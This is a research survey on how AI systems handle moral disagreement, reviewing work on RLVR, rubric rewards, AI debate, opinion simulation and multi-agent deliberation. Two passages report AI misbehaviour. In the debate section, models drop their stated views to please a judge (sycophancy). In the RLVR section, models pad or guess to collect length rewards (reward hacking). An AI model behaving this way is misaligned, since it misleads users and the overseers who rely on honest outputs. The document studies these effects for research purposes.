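1. When people disagree morally, a decision cannot presuppose any moral claim that they contest.
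2. Most actual moral disagreements are partly disagreements about whether there are moral facts.
3. Epistemic solutions, which treat people's opinions as evidence of moral truth, presuppose that there are moral facts. Compromise solutions do not.
4. So most cases require a compromise solution.

Robinson doubts the first step because it is hard to accept without also accepting that a decision cannot presuppose any contested claim. On that view, if Ben denied that falls are dangerous, nobody could take the danger into account, however good the evidence.

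People may also disagree about which method to use. Ben might want a family vote, while Ana wants to find out what is right. If choosing between these methods is a moral question, the first step rules out every answer. Even if it isn't, the first step might seem to rule out any legitimate decision, which Robinson thinks can't be correct.

Robinson also gives a parallel argument for the other side. If there are no moral facts, nothing anyone does matters morally, so a designer loses nothing by assuming that they exist and looking for them. She finds this equally unpersuasive. Without moral facts, it could still matter whether a choice was rational, for instance whether it served people's interests. And if there are moral facts, one of them may be that people who disagree ought to compromise. She does accept that if there were no moral facts, compromise might be the only kind of solution that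 made sense.

Moving from a value dispute to the question of how to settle it doesn't remove the difficulty. In Robinson's example, some people support a seat belt law because it saves lives, and others oppose it because it restricts freedom. An AI system could be unsure about the law but sure that a vote is the right way to decide it. If people also disputed whether to vote, the system would need a method for settling that dispute, and so on. At some level, the designer has to start with one kind of solution without complete agreement or certainty.

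### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson proposes starting with whichever kind of solution carries the least moral risk, which depends on both how likely a moral mistake is and how bad it would be. An option that every plausible moral theory permits has very little moral risk, while destroying the world to end all suffering has an enormous amount, because it might be the worst thing anyone could do.

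Robinson says that adopting one kind of solution means taking a stand on which kind is less risky. The answer depends partly on the information available. A compromise about health care would be risky if the system guessed people's preferences from their Amazon purchases, and looking for a coherent view among the opinions of moral philosophers might be safer. With better information about what people want, the compromise could be safer. Methods that look for moral truth seem designed to reduce moral risk, but they depend on a view about what counts as moral evidence, and people may be less sure of that than of the moral question itself.

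She doesn't say which kind to use in particular cases, and the two applications that follow are not hers. Suppose Ana visits her mother every day and thinks it is unfair that Ben comes once a month, while Ben thinks living four hours away excuses him. They could agree that he will visit twice a month and call on Sundays. If there is a true answer about what he owes, they may have missed it, but the mistake would do little harm and they could change the arrangement next month. A chatbot that tried to work out the true answer could also be wrong, and would probably leave one of them feeling judged. Compromise is the least risky choice here, whether or not there are moral facts.

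Suppose a health service uses an AI system to help decide whether to end home care for 50,000 people at high risk of falling and move them into care homes. Many would sell their houses and could never go back. In a vote, people who will never need care might outnumber those who do. A search for the moral truth would rest on assumptions that much of the public rejects. Neither method looks safe by itself, and Robinson mentions that designers can also choose not to use AI for an especially sensitive decision.

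The health service could instead reduce what is at stake. A trial with 500 people would expose one hundredth as many to a possible wrong, however likely that wrong is. The service could also let people keep their houses during the trial, and look for an option that no plausible moral view condemns, such as offering care-home places while continuing home care for anyone who prefers it. An elected body could then decide after considering the moral arguments.

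Waiting also carries a moral risk. If the other 49,500 people face the same risks as Ana and Ben's mother, moving them would prevent about 9,900 serious falls a year (20% of 49,500). Some would be fatal, and a death is as irreversible as the sale of a house. Moral risk therefore favours a short trial with a fixed decision date over postponing the decision indefinitely.

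## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over

RLVR has made models much better at mathematics and code, and some of that skill might carry over to disputes like Ana and Ben's. A proof and a moral argument can both fail because of a hidden premise. A model that has learned to look for counterexamples in mathematics might notice that Ana's principle would let doctors operate on an unwilling neighbour. But a model trained on answers that are either right or wrong might learn to settle on one answer even when 40 people in 100 would reject it.

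### Predicting how people divide

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can predict disagreement among human annotators. In one task, for example, a model read a social media post and predicted what share of annotators would call it hate speech.

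They used two main measures. The first is the gap |p − q|, averaged over all items, where p is the share of annotators who gave a particular answer and q is the share the model predicts. The second is the correlation, across items, between the variance in the annotators' answers, p(1 − p), and the variance the model's predictions imply, q(1 − q). Variance is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when people split evenly, so a high correlation means that the model predicts more disagreement on items where annotators disagree more.

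Suppose 60% of people say that Ana's mother should stay, so the true variance is 0.24.

| Predicted share for "stay" | Majority right? | Gap | Implied variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 60% | Yes | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40% | No | 0.20 | 0.24 |

If 60% of people hold a view, a model that predicts 95% gets the majority right but misses most of the disagreement, while a model that predicts 40% gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority wrong.

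Ni and colleagues compared five pairs of models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models in each pair shared a base model. One had gone through RLHF, and the other came from DeepSeek's R1 series, which the researchers used to represent RLVR. They ran the RLHF models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The five datasets covered hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotion in online posts. The researchers tested each pair on each dataset, with and without examples in the prompt, for a total of 50 comparisons.

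Researchers tested the models on 1,000 random items from each dataset and on 200 items where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

| Items | Measure | RLVR model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | Gap | 18% |
| Random | Gap | 62% |
| Random | Correlation of variances | 40% |

Judging by the paper's full results, an RLVR model counted as better only if it beat its RLHF counterpart both with and without step-by-step reasoning. If all three setups were equally good, the RLVR model would win about a third of the time. Compared with that baseline, the RLVR models did badly on divided items and well on the gap for random items, while their 40% on the correlation was not significantly different from chance.

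Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On divided items, reasoning step by step reduced the RLHF models' gap in 70% of comparisons. When the prompt contained no examples, the RLVR models' average gap was larger on all five datasets than that of the RLHF models that reasoned, but smaller on four of the five than that of the RLHF models that answered immediately. Making the RLVR models reason longer did not significantly improve their results on divided items.

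### Why RLVR models might miss disagreement

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single answer makes a model less able to represent several defensible answers. They read 40 cases in which R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. One post mocked "the left". R1 did not classify the left as a protected group, while V3 took into account that people who identify with the left might find it offensive.

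Consistent with this explanation, the RLVR models were better at predicting the majority label than at estimating the share of votes. When the researchers asked for the most likely label instead of the share, and sampled ten answers, the RLVR models did better than the RLHF models in 62.5% of comparisons.

Still, 40 cases chosen because two models disagreed can show how those models differ, but not what caused the difference. A model can also score well on the divided items by hedging. Because the minority was always between a third and a half, a model that answered "50%" every time would have a gap of at most 0.17, smaller than the average gap for any of the three kinds of model on any dataset. One small model, which the researchers had trained on human labels, had a gap of only 0.09 on divided chatbot replies. But its correlation on random chatbot replies was 0.003, so it could barely tell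 which replies divide people.

V3 may have benefited in the same way, since its predictions implied more disagreement than R1's in 87.5% of the cases the researchers read. The correlation matters more for a developer who wants a chatbot to recognise that Ana's question divides people and that a question about her mother's bus timetable doesn't. Neither kind of training had a clear advantage on that measure.

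It is also uncertain how much RLVR contributed to the result. Of the RLVR models, only the largest, R1, was trained with it directly. DeepSeek made the smaller ones by training existing models to imitate R1's written reasoning. In the full results for divided items, R1 beat both versions of V3 in 5 of 10 comparisons, while the four smaller models won only 4 of 40. Imitating another model's reasoning may therefore explain much of the poor result. The study gives developers good reason not to assume that better reasoning models will also predict disagreement better, but it is weak evidence that RLVR destroys the ability to do so.

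### The same model before and after reasoning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They compared the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to each possible answer before and after a long stretch of reasoning. The questions were about language, such as whether "she is at home" follows from "she is asleep on a sofa", contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question.

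After reasoning, the models' probabilities were closer to the distribution of human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This sometimes happened even when the model became less likely to pick the most common human answer. On one dataset, five of the seven models got worse at picking it.

The researchers then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. The source of the reasoning explained about 99% of the variation in how often a model picked the most common answer. But the model reading it explained most of the variation in how well the probabilities matched the human distribution, between 68% and 83% depending on the dataset. Chen and colleagues conclude that long reasoning mainly determines which answer ranks first and has much less effect on the probabilities of the others. If this holds for value questions, reasoning could change a chatbot's answer from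 "move her" to "let her stay" without making its probabilities match a 60 to 40 split among people.

The two studies are compatible, because Ni and colleagues compared models with different training, while Chen and colleagues compared the same models with and without their reasoning. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. Both experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, and neither included a dispute like the family's. Judgements about hate speech do at least draw on people's values, unlike most judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

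### Reasoning collapse

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues at Netflix and Duke University (2026) tested reasoning on a company's own judgement calls. They gave models four yes-or-no tasks from a production system, such as deciding whether a user's query breaks Netflix's guidelines on sensitive content. They scored the models against human labels with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights performance on the "yes" and "no" items equally.

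Asking a leading commercial model to reason explicitly lowered its score on three of the four tasks.

| Task | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of queries | 0.901 | 0.887 |
| Sensitivity of responses | 0.622 | 0.619 |
| Quality of text responses | 0.892 | 0.876 |
| Quality of suggested titles | 0.513 | 0.520 |

These differences are small. The difference was larger for the sensitivity of responses when the researchers took a majority vote over eight answers. The score was 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it.

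Dong and colleagues then trained two open models of about 7 billion parameters with RLVR, rewarding any answer that matched the human label. One of them, Qwen2.5, had scored 0.805 on sensitive queries when it reasoned before answering. After standard training, it scored 0.749, and its typical response shrank from about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 170. They call this reasoning collapse. In mathematics, successful RLVR usually makes answers longer and more accurate. Here, Qwen got the reward faster by guessing the label, so training discouraged it from reasoning at length.

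Rewarding length directly made things worse. Qwen wrote repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its score fell to 0.210. When the researchers penalised answers that fell short of a target length, it padded them with filler and scored 0.760. The version that worked paid for length only when the answer was correct:

reward = 1 + 0.0002 × length, for a correct answer of fewer than 1,000 tokens.

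Correct answers earned more the longer they were, about 1.03 for 170 tokens and 1.20 for 980, while wrong answers earned 0. Qwen's score rose to 0.851, which is 0.102 higher than after standard training but only 0.046 higher than before any training.

The other model, Mistral-7B, benefited from reasoning on all four tasks and improved further under all three versions of RLVR tested. On sensitive queries, the best version raised its score from 0.724 to 0.802. Dong and colleagues think Qwen did worse because its heavy training in mathematics had given it a rigid style of reasoning. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

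The study trained only small models, and its scores count only one label per item as correct, which hides any disagreement. The annotators were applying Netflix's guidelines, so a high score means a model has learned to apply a standard somebody else chose, whereas Ana and Ben disagree about the standard itself.

In the same study, the commercial model adopted 1,500 personas in turn, and its score on one task ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. The researchers attribute much of the apparent error to a mismatch in reasoning style and propose training models to choose a suitable persona for each task. But some low-scoring personas may represent people who would disagree with Netflix's annotators.

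### Rewards from written rubrics

Developers can use a rubric to reward the content of a reply without deciding in advance whether "move her" or "let her stay" is correct. A second model checks the reply against the written criteria. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of moral dilemmas, each with a human-written rubric. It found that models' scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning were largely useless for predicting their scores on the dilemmas. On average, the models satisfied 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes, but only 65% of those about the logical process of moral reasoning.

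That counts against the idea that skill at checkable problems carries over automatically. However, Zhu and Lazar reanalysed the benchmark and found that some of the apparent weakness came from the rubrics' wording and omissions. They conclude that current models can identify and weigh the considerations in a structured dilemma, though the models may fail in messier situations. If the rubrics measure moral reasoning imperfectly, that may also partly explain its weak link with mathematics.

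Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used these rubrics for training. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a good point and negative for a fault. The reward is

(weight of good points made ÷ weight of all good points) − (weight of faults committed ÷ weight of all faults).

Suppose a rubric for Ana's question gives 3 points for stating the risks accurately, 3 for taking her mother's request seriously and 1 for mentioning the cost. Neither recommendation earns points by itself. The rubric also lists two faults, with 3 fault points for advising Ana to deceive her mother and 1 for insulting Ben. A reply that covers the risks and the request and commits no fault scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If it also suggests telling the mother that the care home is only a holiday, it incurs 3 of the 4 fault points, which subtracts 0.75 and leaves a score of about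 0.11.

Training needs a very large number of such scores, and using GPT-5 as the judge would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a much smaller judge to copy GPT-5's scores. The two agreed 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas and 69% of the time on questions that asked for reasoning within a particular moral theory. The most successful training method raised the average score on everyday dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.44 to 0.69 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. So RLVR can improve moral reasoning as a rubric defines it.

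Zhang and colleagues expected moral questions to need a training method that preserves variety, because several answers can be defensible. They compared four methods that seek the highest reward with one that tries to produce different good replies in proportion to their reward. The variety-preserving method did no better than the best of the others. They also took 500 high-scoring replies to each of several questions and mapped them by meaning. The replies to moral dilemmas clustered more tightly than the solutions to mathematics problems.

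In one dilemma, a brand has sent a fashion blogger a poor-quality dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. The paper prints six replies from models trained in three ways. All six list similar considerations, compare the same two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. A chatbot trained like this might advise every family to try a daily carer and review this later. That is often sensible, but it doesn't help a family that cannot afford a carer.

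Zhang and colleagues take the clustering to show that moral reasoning may not need methods that preserve variety. But the clustering may be due more to the rewards than to the nature of moral reasoning. A checker in mathematics normally looks only at the final answer, so any route to it earns the same reward. A rubric scores the considerations a reply mentions, which pushes all replies towards the same list. Zhang and colleagues accept that their finding depends on how they built the reward. A rubric that gave full marks to several lines of argument might produce more variety, and Zhu and Lazar recommend that future tests allow more than one reasonable way to work through a case.

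### Debate without a known answer

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 that two equally capable models should argue opposite sides while a person or weaker model judges. Developers could train the models by rewarding the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

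Most experiments have used questions with known answers, so that researchers could see whether the judge chose correctly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead used moral dilemmas and contested questions. They first asked four models 300 questions, repeating each one several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's consistent answer as its prior belief. This is a limited sense of "belief", since a model may give the same answer each time only because that answer is common in its training data.

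The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their prior beliefs. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the positions they had stated beforehand. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that it is harder to argue convincingly for something one doesn't believe.

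A simpler explanation is that the judge and the debaters had learned similar opinions, so a model arguing for its prior belief was often arguing for the side the judge already favoured. Swapping the debaters' sides doesn't remove this advantage, because whichever model argues for that side gets it. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge's decisions on a given question favoured the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating and whichever side each took. The researchers suggest that the judge's own prior beliefs played a substantial part in this.

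The researchers also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments that the same model had made for and against its own prior belief, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 generally rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant, so the more persuasive side did not have the better arguments by this measure. However, AI judges assessed both persuasiveness and argument quality, and people might have judged differently.

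Two other findings matter for training models this way. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing. When a model could choose which side to defend, it often abandoned its earlier answer if the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with it, but rarely did so without that description. Rewarding models for winning could therefore strengthen sycophancy.

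If two models debated the family's question, one might point out that an alarm brings help after a fall but doesn't prevent the fall, or that Ana's argument has a premise Ben rejects. Either point could help Ana. But the verdict would show only which side persuaded that judge, and no answer key exists to check whether the judge was right. Developers would also need a judge that can change its mind, and they may not have one, because models judging divisive questions in other experiments tended to keep their initial position.

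### What a rising score can show

In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (2024), Matt Prewitt argues that no test could settle whether a model has become better at value judgements. Prewitt compares this with chess, where players have good reason to learn from programs because the rules determine who has won. A test of moral judgement, by contrast, has to rely on what some people say is right, and nobody can check that independently, as Schuster and Kilov also argue.

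Prewitt adds that scores could improve because people's views change. Suppose a chatbot predicts that 95% of people would let the mother stay when 60% would, a gap of 0.35. If many families ask the chatbot and adopt its view, the share might rise to 90%. The gap would then be 0.05, although the chatbot had learned nothing. To someone looking only at the scores, it would seem much better at understanding what people think.

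This is a serious problem for any test that scores models against current opinion. Developers could reduce it by collecting people's judgements before showing them a chatbot's answer, but that would not remove the influence of their earlier chatbot conversations. Prewitt goes too far in concluding that we can never learn anything worth taking seriously from such measurements. A developer can find out whether a chatbot states the risk of a fall correctly, detects that a principle contradicts something Ana said earlier, and gives the same advice when she rewords her question. A model that improved on all three would be more useful to her, even if nobody could prove that its final recommendation was right.

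## Whether models capture and reconcile opposing views

Even if nobody can prove a chatbot's recommendation right, the chatbot could tell Ana how other people's opinions are split and help her see how her reasons relate to Ben's. Researchers test the first ability by comparing models' answers with opinion surveys. To test the second, they have borrowed a measure from research on citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to work out recommendations on a political question.

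### Early survey comparisons

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each of 60 demographic groups, they compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of the group that chose it. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove it. Some models trained with human feedback leaned left. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

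Esin Durmus and colleagues made a similar comparison between countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer from another country's perspective, its answers moved closer to those of people there, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into a country's language did not reliably bring the answers closer.

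Developers replaced those models long ago, but researchers still use both sets of questions. Santurkar also observed that base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training on ordinary text, matched the public's answers more closely than models that had also gone through post-training, such as instruction tuning and RLHF. This observation has become more important since.

### Describing a population and imitating its members

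Later studies reached different conclusions about whether models can simulate public opinion. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that researchers had been testing two different abilities. A model can imitate many individual people, whose answers are then combined to give the population's opinion, or it can state directly what share of people would give each answer.

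They tested both on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey, using the base and post-trained versions of three open models. To test imitation, they had each model answer in its own words, as an interviewee would, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. They did this for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes.

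One of their measures is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the survey's. The table gives the average errors.

| Model | Stating shares: base | Stating shares: post-trained | Imitating people: base | Imitating people: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
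| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at imitating people, but made two of them better at stating what share of people would give each answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the only leading commercial model in the study, had the lowest error at stating these shares, 0.142. So if Ana wants to know how many people would let her mother stay, asking a chatbot for an estimate would probably be more accurate than having it play a hundred different people and counting their answers.

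The base models had an advantage at imitation, but they beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. An even split gives each of the four options 25% and produces an error of 0.271. The base models did better on a second measure, which treats an answer as less wrong if it is close to the right one on an ordered scale, beating the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The models also got the size of differences between groups wrong. The base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If 60% of older people and 40% of adult children would let the mother stay, the real gap is 20 points. A base model with the average error would show a gap of 14 points, and a post-trained model would show a gap of 40. From the post-trained model, Ana could conclude that the generations are far more divided than they are.

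Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model always plays a helpful assistant, so when it imitates a Republican it produces an assistant's idea of a Republican. A simpler possibility is that post-training reduces the variety of everything a model writes. Their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also covers only economic questions, and it uses fairly small models because the makers of leading models don't release the base versions.

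### How post-training narrows the range

Commercial post-training combines many aims, so comparing a model before and after it does not show which part caused the narrowing. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, isolated one possible cause by training models towards one side of a value disagreement.

The researchers' questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of six such values. They left all the questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effect would spread to those topics. They then tested the models, first by asking the questions neutrally and then by telling the models which value to follow.

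As intended, models trained directly on the favoured answers soon chose that side almost every time when asked the neutral question, including on work and family. But they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. For example, if Ben asked a chatbot trained to favour personal choice how someone who puts family duty first would see his mother's case, it might still pick the answer that favours personal choice.

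This could mean that the model can identify which answer fits family duty but doesn't give it, or that it can no longer tell. Dierking and colleagues checked by describing a value and asking only which of the two answers expressed it. Models also failed this simpler test on most of the questions where they failed to follow the instruction. Further training on the simpler test alone restored much of the lost ability and left the model's default answers mostly unchanged. A developer can therefore give a chatbot a default view while preserving its ability to explain the opposite one.

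Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, though more training weakened this ability as well. The training was far more one-sided than a commercial developer's would be, so the experiment shows a danger but not how badly it affects the chatbots people use.

### Training a model on the range

If training towards one answer narrows the range of a model's answers, training on the whole distribution might restore it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether the benefit extends to unseen questions. Jo trained a very small model (1 billion parameters) on soft labels for 70% of 1,506 questions from Santurkar's collection.

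On a measure that accounts for how far apart the options are, the average error fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones. The model had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But part of the improvement may have come simply from the model becoming less confident. When Jo adjusted the original model's confidence by the same factor on every question, without any training, the error fell to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement on unseen questions.

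Training on one topic usually improved predictions on others too. In a further experiment with eight topics, error fell for all but one combination of training and test topics. The gains were largest for related topics; for example, training on politics improved predictions about trust in institutions. A model trained on surveys about health care and family life might therefore better predict opinion on the mother's case, but Jo did not test private dilemmas.

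The training had side effects that were hard to foresee. The model trained on opinion surveys got worse at a general-knowledge test. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for instance, something they read besides books. That copy got better at the test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without the punchline. A larger model might be less prone to these side effects.

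Other researchers have tried to keep a model's range of answers without losing the benefits of post-training. Sorensen proposes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 40 datasets to infer from examples what range of answers a task calls for. He reports that it makes models better at following instructions and representing varied views. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set a target, for example that 60% of replies to a question should favour one option. A judge model classifies each reply, and training improves the replies while keeping the mix close to the target.

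### Group values in pretrained models

Surveys are expensive, and nobody has surveyed every group on every question. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, try to extract a group's values from what a base model has already learned instead of surveying people.

Suppose a developer wants to know what people over 75 think. The method starts with a list of questions, perhaps about motorcycles, risky operations and living alone, and gives each a random answer. It then changes the answers one at a time to find the set in which the base model can most easily predict each answer from the others. If older people in the set defend a neighbour's right to refuse an operation, then "she should stay" will probably fit better than "she should move" as an answer about a woman living alone. The developer then shows the finished set to a chatbot as examples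 of the group's views and asks it new questions.

In the main experiment, these invented examples worked about as well as examples labelled from the surveys. On questions from Durmus's international collection, the chatbot predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with the invented examples and 71.2% with the survey-labelled ones. On American questions, the figures for political groups were 81.9% and 81.0%.

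Mahbub and colleagues tested whether this was because the examples were consistent with each other or only because most of them were correct. They changed some answers to make the set less consistent while keeping the same number correct. Scores on both surveys fell by about eight points. A consistent set seems to help the chatbot work out an outlook it can apply to new questions.

The method improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it made them worse for Brazil. It also improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for political independents, who don't share a party's outlook. Consistency may be a poor guide to people whose opinions don't form a neat pattern. The researchers suggest asking real people from such groups the questions the model is least certain about, which worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary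 questions.

The survey scores also count only the most common answer in each group. A chatbot could correctly tell Ana that most people over 75 would stay at home without telling her whether the majority is 55% or 95%. Because the method favors answers that fit together, it could also make a group seem more uniform than it is.

### Measuring shared reasoning

Someone could know exactly how opinion divides and still not see how another person gets from their reasons to their conclusion. Flechtner therefore tests models for meta-consensus, a shared understanding that people can have without agreeing. The test calculates the Deliberative Reason Index before and after a discussion. For each pair of participants, it finds the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their rankings of the options, then measures the gap between the two correlations. The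 index is 1 − 2 × (average gap).

Suppose Ana and Ben's ratings of the reasons have a correlation of 0.2 and their rankings of the options a correlation of 0.6. The gap is 0.4, so their index is 1 − 2(0.4) = 0.2. They agree more about what to do than about the reasons. If they talked until the correlation between their ratings rose to 0.5, the index would be 0.8. If the correlation between their rankings fell to 0.2 instead, the index would reach 1, because they would then disagree as much about the options as about the reasons. For a group of five, the index is the average over all ten pairs.

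In *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), Niemeyer, Veri, Dryzek and Bächtiger applied the index to 19 human forums and found that how much the index rose depended on the conditions. Group building, in which members practise the norms of good discussion together, helped most.

The index also has a flaw, because it can give two people a high score when their answers are barely related. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.05 and their rankings a correlation of −0.05, the gap is only 0.1 and they score 0.8. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026), one of the index's inventors, simulated groups whose members answered entirely at random. With a somewhat different version of the formula, groups of 30 scored about 0.39 on average and groups of 100 about 0.68. Veri's proposed correction for weak correlations lowers these scores to 0.13 and −0.09. The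 correction barely changed the results for five real Swiss assemblies, so the flaw matters mostly where answers may be close to random, as a model's can be.

### Models deliberating with each other

Flechtner tested groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, health care and bioethics. He used 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two that mixed models from different developers. Some groups received only a short instruction to deliberate, while others received detailed advice, such as to consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. Both sets answered the survey before and after two rounds of discussion. A third set answered it twice without any discussion. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

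The table compares the agents with people. The agents' index and diversity figures come from groups that received the detailed advice. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

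The agents' discussions scored close to the human level on an automated measure of qualities such as justification and respect. But the index rose less than a third as much as it did for people. The agents also started out much more alike than people did, and moved slightly apart while people moved closer together. Flechtner says the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different parts of a view they already shared. Five such agents discussing the mother's case might agree at once on a trial period with a carer and spend both rounds planning it.

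The gain of 0.029 is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. Flechtner writes that the effect is not significant after a topic-level correction for multiple tests, but his table gives a corrected p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. The text may refer to separate tests for each topic and the table to one test across all of them. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a conference abstract on the same runs, calls the improvement "small but reliable", although it also reports that the improvement is not significant after the topic-level correction.

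The comparison with people is also uneven. The figure for models is their gain over groups that had no discussion, whereas the figure for people is the change from before to after, part of which might have happened without discussion. The interval for people, 0.026 to 0.196, overlaps with the interval for models. Members of citizens' assemblies usually have days to talk and can question experts, while the agents had two rounds and no new information.

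Flechtner ran the agents at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word. This makes runs easier to repeat but reduces variety, so it probably explains some of the low starting diversity. Groups that start so close together also have little room to converge. But mixing models from different developers raised starting diversity only to about 9.5, which suggests that the models are also alike.

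Flechtner considers it significant that the agents did worst on ethically contested topics. The index rose by about 0.24 on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. But people hardly improved on Swiss health care either. Veri's figures for 56 people in an assembly on Swiss health costs, apparently the same assembly, show a rise from 0.26 to 0.27.

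### Giving the agents different views

The agents might have been so similar only because they all received the same instructions. In a pilot study, Flechtner therefore gave them the views of real citizens. He sorted the members of three assemblies into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations, and had a model write a short description of each cluster's outlook. Each of the five agents in a group then received one of these descriptions.

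This raised the starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Over 60 discussions it changed by −0.058, not significantly different from zero. Agreement on the considerations rose by 0.077 in the human assemblies on the same topics and by 0.066 among the agents. Agreement on the options rose by 0.104 in the human assemblies but did not change among the agents.

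Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions, while people do the reverse. The figures don't establish this, since something other than their conclusions could have led the agents to share more considerations. Each agent also had instructions to adopt its viewpoint consistently in both the discussion and the survey, which would discourage changes of opinion. Every cluster got one agent, whatever its size. On one topic, one agent represented a single citizen and another represented 14, so the groups of agents were more polarised than the assembly had been. The pilot does show that giving agents different opinions is not enough to make them deliberate as people do.

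Flechtner reports that a separate study, Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), gave the survey to 54 individual models and compared their answers with those of 526 people in 24 deliberations. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. Of the 54 models, 23 were consistently worse than people, and the other 31 were about level with them. Newer models and reasoning models were not consistently better than the rest. The people had just finished deliberating, whereas the models had not read a transcript, so it would be fairer to compare the models with people who had not yet deliberated, or to let the models read what was said.

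All these experiments used off-the-shelf models. Developers have since released newer ones, which might do better, particularly if trained for this purpose. For now, there is no good evidence that groups of models can reconcile opposing views as people sometimes do, even though their transcripts are polite and well argued.

### Stand-ins and aids

These results count most heavily against using models in place of people. Suppose the health service that is deciding whether to end home care had a thousand simulated pensioners debate the plan instead of consulting real ones. The simulation would have to start with the opinions pensioners actually hold and then change them as a real discussion would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which tests simulated discussion against a real deliberative poll, treats these as separate requirements. Giving the simulated pensioners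 the right ages and incomes does not meet the first requirement if the model is wrong about how age and income relate to opinion, and a lively debate does not show that their opinions change as real people's would.

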